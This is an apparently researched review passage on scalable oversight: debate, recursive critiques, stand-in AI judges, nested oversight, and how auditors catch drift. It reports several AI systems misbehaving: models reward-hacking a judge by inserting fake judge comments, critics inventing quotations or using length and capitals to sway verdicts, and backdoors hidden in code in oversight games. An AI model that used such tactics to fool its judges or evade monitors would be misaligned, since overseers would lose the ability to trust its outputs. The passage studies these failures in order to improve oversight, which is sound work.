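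Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn, so no debate was longer than 600 words. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded research into such flights and then concluded that they were not viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Unlike the judge in the dispute over profits, who could open the ledger, these judges could not check the debaters' claims, because the researchers had told them not to look anything up.

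Of the 92 judges who read a debate, 38 (41.3%) answered the question correctly beforehand and 53 (57.6%) did afterward. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate condition.

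After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. Random guessing would also have improved the group's score, which started below 50%, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. After a consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%, so whether people changed their answer had almost nothing to do with whether it was right. The evidence that debate judges end up more accurate than consultancy judges is weaker, because chance could easily produce the difference between their final scores (57.6% and 48.8%) in groups of this size.

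Debate also did not overcome false beliefs in most cases. Of the 45 judges who began with the wrong view of the general topic, 9 answered the narrower question correctly before the debate and 20 after it. Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their original question, but this result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

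### Confidence, votes and discussion

Someone supervising an AI system could keep only the verdicts that judges are sure of. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgments made after debates, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left 27.6% of the verdicts. Filtering therefore gives more accurate labels, but people spend most of their judging time on verdicts that are discarded.

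Weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more influence, had the highest accuracy (65.3%), but no judges voted as a group. The researchers formed 72 groups of three afterward from people who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have decided. Weighted voting gave the right answer for 33 groups before the debate and 47 after it. Simple majorities gave the right answer for 31 and 45, only two fewer each time.

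Discussion did little to improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the same debate, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. When a person exchanged arguments with two AI models, human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Extra judges therefore seem more useful voting independently than talking, although the experiment did not compare the two with equal resources.

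### The same debates with AI judges

The results were mixed when the researchers replaced the human judges with AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about the topic before judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Each model had to answer from the assigned point of view but also revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

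Larger panels of models did no better than smaller ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear whether the different models or the different personas helped.

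### Moving the human further up a chain of critiques

In their experiments on recursive critiques, Wen and colleagues varied the stage at which a person enters, from answering a question alone to judging two critiques of critiques. In the first five rows of the table, people judged other people's work. In the last four, they judged the output of a smaller or larger version of the AI model Qwen2.5. Each cell gives the accuracy and average time for one person at that stage.

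| Test | Answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6 min | 82.5%, 14.6 min | 90.6%, 15.5 min | 93.8%, 14.1 min |
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4 min | 58.1%, 17.0 min | 60.9%, 15.8 min | 67.2%, 14.2 min |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8 min | 78.7%, 13.9 min | 84.4%, 10.3 min | Not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0%, 16.7 min | 75.0%, 16.0 min | 79.7%, 15.0 min | Not tested |
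| Civil service exam | 69.7%, 16.3 min | 84.4%, 15.5 min | 85.9%, 12.6 min | Not tested |
| Harder mathematics, smaller model | 43.8%, 23.2 min | 53.1%, 22.9 min | 56.3%, 23.9 min | 54.7%, 16.6 min |
| Harder mathematics, larger model | 43.8%, 23.2 min | 68.8%, 25.4 min | 70.3%, 21.3 min | 65.6%, 22.9 min |
| Harder English, smaller model | 34.4%, 22.4 min | 59.4%, 17.6 min | 67.2%, 18.1 min | 64.1%, 16.5 min |
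| Harder English, larger model | 34.4%, 22.4 min | 67.2%, 16.6 min | 64.1%, 15.5 min | 71.9%, 16.9 min |

People at later stages had more to read but usually took no longer. When people wrote everything, the last person's time was a small part of the total. In school mathematics, the last person took 14 minutes to reach a verdict on two critiques of critiques, but the verdict and all the work it relied on took about 104 minutes. In English reading, the total was about 117 minutes.

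When AI wrote the lower levels, each verdict took only 15 to 25 minutes of human time. Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the model's answers. Going from critiques to critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four AI settings and raised it in the fourth. If each test had 64 questions, as seems likely from the percentages, people got one, two and three fewer questions right in the first three settings and five more right in the fourth. These results don't clearly show that people judge AI output better at higher levels of critique.

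Human judges often added little to what the model had already worked out. Their accuracy was between 1.6 points lower and 8.6 points higher than the AI's own accuracy one stage below. The researchers had removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so these figures exclude cases where every answer the judge saw would have been wrong.

People judged at every stage in the first five tests and only at the end in the last four. That resembles the difference between the level-anchored and end-anchored roles, but the questions also differed, so the results can't show which arrangement is better. The harder mathematics problems, for instance, came from the end of the exam.

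### What the experiments leave untested

A 600-word debate is short enough to read in full, and the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran averaged only about 1,000 words. None of these debates went through several levels of subclaims, so they didn't test whether a correct verdict on one narrow dispute gives the right answer to a much larger question. They also weren't designed to include obfuscated arguments.

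The researchers needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy, but human oversight matters most where nobody has such answers. Researchers usually compromise by testing whether AI help can raise non-experts to an expert's level, hoping that the same help would raise experts above their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, adds that suitable tasks are hard to find, because ordinary RLHF works well enough for simple tasks and training with debate cannot get started on tasks too complex for current AI.

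The debaters also had no training against these judges. Claude Opus 4.5 followed a prompt to defend a statement the researchers had written. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average debates, not the worst ones a debater could produce by searching for the judge's blind spots.

There is even less evidence about judging separate steps. The research organization Ought (2020) had experts make true or false claims about film reviews and build small trees of supporting subclaims and quotations. Other experts added quotations that undermined the claims. Each participant then judged one step without seeing the rest, and a claim passed only if every step did. Accuracy was 55% when people saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when there was a level of subclaims between the claim and the quotations. Ought chose the rules for combining judgments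 after seeing the data, and other rules gave lower figures.

The extra level required about 32 judgments per claim instead of 7, and the results did not show whether it made a real difference. Nine false claims passed under one of the combining rules, and for eight of them the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ought did not have anyone judge a whole debate about the same claims.

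No study appears to compare a final verdict with feedback at every level on the same task and for the same number of human hours. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) comes closest, describing what people would have to do in the simplest versions of debate and recursive reward modeling. In both, a critic objects to a model's answer and people judge whether the objection is valid. In recursive reward modeling, they also rate the answer.

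Experiments on summaries have tested parts of both methods. When a summary's author had deliberately hidden flaws, people found them 45% of the time with model-written critiques and 27% of the time without them. In an earlier trial, eight critiques increased the number of flaws people reported per summary from 0.74 to 1.31, while the average time stayed at about 6.3 minutes. These results support the idea behind recursive reward modeling that a trained assistant can make people better evaluators.

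To test debate, the researchers tried to tell honest answers from misleading ones using a model's prediction of how helpful people would find the best critique of each answer. This was less accurate than using a model trained directly on human judgments of whether answers had flaws. The researchers warned that their critic may have favored trivial objections, and that debate might still work with larger models. No person gave the verdicts in this test, and it measured a different outcome from the test of human assistance, so the two results can't be compared.

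A direct comparison would have to set the number of human hours in advance. One hundred hours would be enough for about 545 debate verdicts at 11 minutes each, or 400 labels at 15 minutes each, with 100 at each of four levels. Researchers could train one system on the verdicts and another on the labels, then test both on new questions of the same kind.

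## When a trained model takes the human's place

In both debate and the hierarchical methods, trained models give most of the verdicts, because even small training experiments need far more verdicts than people can give. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps, using 256 verdicts per step, or 76,800 in all. At the 11 minutes people took to judge a short debate, they would need over 14,000 hours to give the verdicts for one such run.

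Many of the outputs are also too long to read. In their post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers point out that an AI agent's attempt at a single task can be millions of tokens long. Wu and colleagues' labelers took over 12 hours to read a book of about 120,000 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens would take about 100 hours.

A stand-in judge is a trained model that gives verdicts in place of the human. Developers can train one on a sample of human verdicts or instruct an existing language model to judge. The second method requires no human verdicts, and the standard for judging comes from the instructions and the model's earlier training.

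### One stand-in or several

To replace the human, debate needs a trained model only for the final verdict, while a hierarchy needs one for the feedback at every level. This includes the human's part in iterated amplification, which the model *H*′ takes over. The same model may fill all the roles in a hierarchy.

A model that replaces the human judge in a debate always reads the same kind of text, but the debaters keep changing, and training rewards them for whatever the model accepts. Suppose the model learned from disputes in which both sides quoted real receipts. It may later face a debater who quotes an auditor who doesn't exist. Nothing in the model's training data resembles this, and the debater does it because the model has accepted it before and training rewarded that.

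In a hierarchy, unfamiliar inputs also come from the level below. When Wu and colleagues trained models to summarize books, each new model changed the summaries that the next level received. If one model rates every level, it may also apply what it learned from offices to regions, and an agent at any level can exploit the same flaw in that model.

*PromptOps* (2026) calls this kind of failure judge drift, in which a judge that hasn't changed agrees with people less because the cases it is given have changed.

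To audit a model that replaces the human judge in a debate, a person can read a finished debate, give a verdict and compare it with the model's. This takes 36 minutes in the dispute over the firm's profit. If the verdicts differ, the person knows that something went wrong, but not which statement misled the model. In a hierarchy, the person rates a sample from each level and can see which level has the problem.

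This works only if the auditor keeps separate figures for each level. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in quality in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when a trusted model scored 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same number of scores. An auditor who averages over ledgers, offices and regions could similarly miss a failing model that stands in for the human at the office level.

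### Google DeepMind's experiment

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success in training debaters, but the researchers assigned the debaters wrong answers half the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the debater that answers the question chooses its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how the reward is given.

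The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the baseline, the model (Alice) wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic (Bob), who had up to 50, 100 or 150 words to argue against the solution. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a separate run that rewarded correct answers directly and served as an approximate ceiling.

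| Training reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. After accuracy peaked, it stayed near that level with debate but fell in the baseline while rewards kept rising. This difference matters more in practice than the size of the gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training and need a method that doesn't get worse if they continue too long.

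The baseline model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Alice and Bob then exploited it sooner, but letting Alice reply to Bob's critique almost restored the accuracy seen with the normal judge. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak.

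Asking Alice to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made hacking worse, even though such steps should have been easier to check. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still gave a single verdict on the answer, so this didn't test feedback at every level.

The experiment had only three baseline runs and four debate runs, all in mathematics. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch for Alice's solutions, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking. Both models also belong to the same family, so the gap between them is a poor substitute for the gap between people and a much more capable system.

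### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, he exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques. He won almost every exchange, and accuracy collapsed. Even with a limit, he used capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic, irrefutable mistake. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations. Instructions to be an "Honest Broker" made no lasting difference, because the reward favored attacking. The researchers think debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict the players.

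Wells and colleagues found much the same in 2026, in an experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes as similar. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems before training, which the DeepMind researchers believe is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two results are therefore hard to compare directly, but in both experiments the critic found weaknesses in the judge.

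How much this matters depends on what the debate is for. The DeepMind researchers keep only Alice's first response when the model is in use, so they can tolerate a dishonest Bob if he makes her solutions better. Someone who uses a debate to check a particular answer can't, because a dishonest critic can get correct answers rejected. Restricting critics also has a drawback, since a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

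Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. Gould and colleagues approximated training by selecting the best of many attempts, and found that improving the critic added little. But in DeepMind's early runs, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice performed the same as the baseline or worse.

A judge's measured accuracy does not reliably predict whether a model will learn to exploit it during training. In an experiment by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, yet on hard problems the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. The researchers multiplied how often the model produced each kind of empty answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the judge with the kind of answer that had the highest product.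 The researchers had planted these answers in the model beforehand because it rarely produced them naturally. Still, the result suggests auditing the judge together with the model it will train.

Theoretical work by Lechner and colleagues gives another reason for caution, showing that a little noise in the verdicts debaters learn from can reduce accuracy disproportionately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also casts doubt on fully automated training, because debate had mixed effects on its language-model judges.

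### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, examines when a model standing in for the human judge gives better verdicts. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, played by the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its own solution without a critic. The strong model never had to argue for an assigned answer, unlike in the usual consultancy.

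The table shows how much debate changed the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. For a sample of transcripts, it also shows how often the judge had checked the solution for itself when its verdict was correct.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
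| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic had no real advantage at this, and the judge mostly summarized what it had read. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

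Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which matters in training because accepting them rewards bad work. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference. The two conditions fit the data but are only a hypothesis, because the study tested just five pairings. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing also fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The study didn't train a model on these verdicts, so it can't show whether the conditions would still hold under training. DeepMind's results give some reason to doubt that they would. When its researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognize right and wrong solutions himself.

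### Nested oversight

In nested oversight, the arrangement that Engels studied, people supervise only the first model, and each trusted model then supervises a stronger one. If the overseer's Elo rating in an oversight game is *G* and the rating of the system trying to evade it is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the game gives the overseer a 200-point advantage over an equally capable system, and the final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one model in between, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so both win 18% of the time. A third step reduces this to 16%. If the total gap is 1,000 points, the best plan has four steps and succeeds about 3% of the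 time.

Of the four games Engels tested, debate had by far the highest estimated success rate, 51.7% at a gap of 400 points. But a debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. More encouragingly, stronger models were better at judging debates but hardly better at misleading judges. In the game about backdoors hidden in code, stronger models improved more as attackers than as inspectors, though mainly because more of their backdoors worked.

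These are projections, because Engels tested only single steps between models instructed to deceive, then used the fitted ratings to project results for a series of steps. Failures at different steps could be related, which might make the series either more or less reliable than projected.

Nested oversight gives people a weaker role than either debate or a hierarchy. In those two, people can judge some of the same work as the model that stands in for them and correct that model, but in nested oversight no new human feedback reaches the later models. If the first overseer has learned to favor tidy reports, the second may learn the same preference and pass it on, and no person sees the reports that would reveal the mistake. Adding human ratings at the later steps would help, but it would also make the arrangement more like a hierarchy.

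### What people decide when they label only samples

At Netflix, a language model judged hundreds of thousands of short texts a week, each explaining why a viewer might like a recommended title (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). People rated about 300 new texts a week. When the model's agreement with these raters fell too far, an automated process proposed new instructions for the model that a person had to approve.

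Humans do a tiny share of the judging here, and counterfactual dependence is weak for any one text because changing one rater's label would have left almost every other verdict the same. Different labels throughout would still have produced a different judge. Traceability is only statistical, since people can agree to rely on a judge whose tested error rate is low enough, but they can't tell from that rate which of its verdicts are wrong.

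Setting the standard is the part of the human's role that survives best when a trained model takes over. Netflix's writing experts defined what makes an explanation acceptable, and raters wrote down why each rejected one failed. Kong and colleagues then adjusted the model's instructions until both its verdicts and its reasons came closer to the raters'. Matching the reasons matters because a model that rejects the right texts for the wrong reasons may fail when the texts change.

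The DeepMind researchers give people a similar role in debate training. People would design the rules, audit the results and improve the protocol, but would not directly evaluate the AI's output. The researchers' judge had never learned from human verdicts on these debates, so people set its standard mainly by writing its instructions. Writing instructions that set a standard is easier for mathematics, where the standard is a correct answer, than for deciding whether a firm is well run.

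### How much checking would reveal drift

The number of verdicts checked matters more than the percentage checked. If a new kind of mistake affects 1% of verdicts, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one example, whether the trained model has given 30,000 verdicts or 300,000. If the mistake affects one verdict in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

Noticing that a familiar kind of error has become more common can take more checks. It takes about 220 to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and about 4,400 to detect a rise from 5% to 6%. For the firm's accounts, 220 checks of debate verdicts would take 132 hours. A hierarchy would need 220 checks at each of its four levels, which would also take 132 hours in total with the same times for ledgers and sums, and would show which level has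 changed.

Those numbers assume a single test at the end. Auditors who repeat an ordinary test after every new label will eventually see a change that isn't there. When Li tried this, it gave false alarms in 75% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimates that stay valid however often people look at them. People check more of the cases where human labels are hard to predict, but every case has some chance of selection. If a case with a 5% chance is checked, it counts 20 times to correct for the uneven sampling. The estimates stay valid even if the model's judgments are biased or several models share the same errors. On a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate an average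 to within a range of 10 percentage points.

Having people label a fixed set of cases once, then retesting the trained judge on them at regular intervals, takes less human work. Li shows that this can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system it evaluates. But it would have missed the hacking in DeepMind's baseline. The judge there never changed, so its scores on the fixed cases would have stayed the same while Alice learned to fool it with new ones. To find that problem, people have to check a random sample of new output.

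The checks also have to start early. In the main runs by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, each empty answer that training exploited had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time the exploitation was measurable. Checking about 1.3% of responses at random would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 234 rewarded instances, and would have taken about 1,000 checks over a full run.

Seeing an example helps only if the auditor recognizes it as a mistake. Most people would notice a solution in which Alice pretends to be the judge, but they would be less likely to notice the well-defended wrong answers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, where raters made more errors after the model was trained on human approval. If those raters had audited a stand-in that accepted the same answers, they would often have agreed with it, and the audit would have found no drift.
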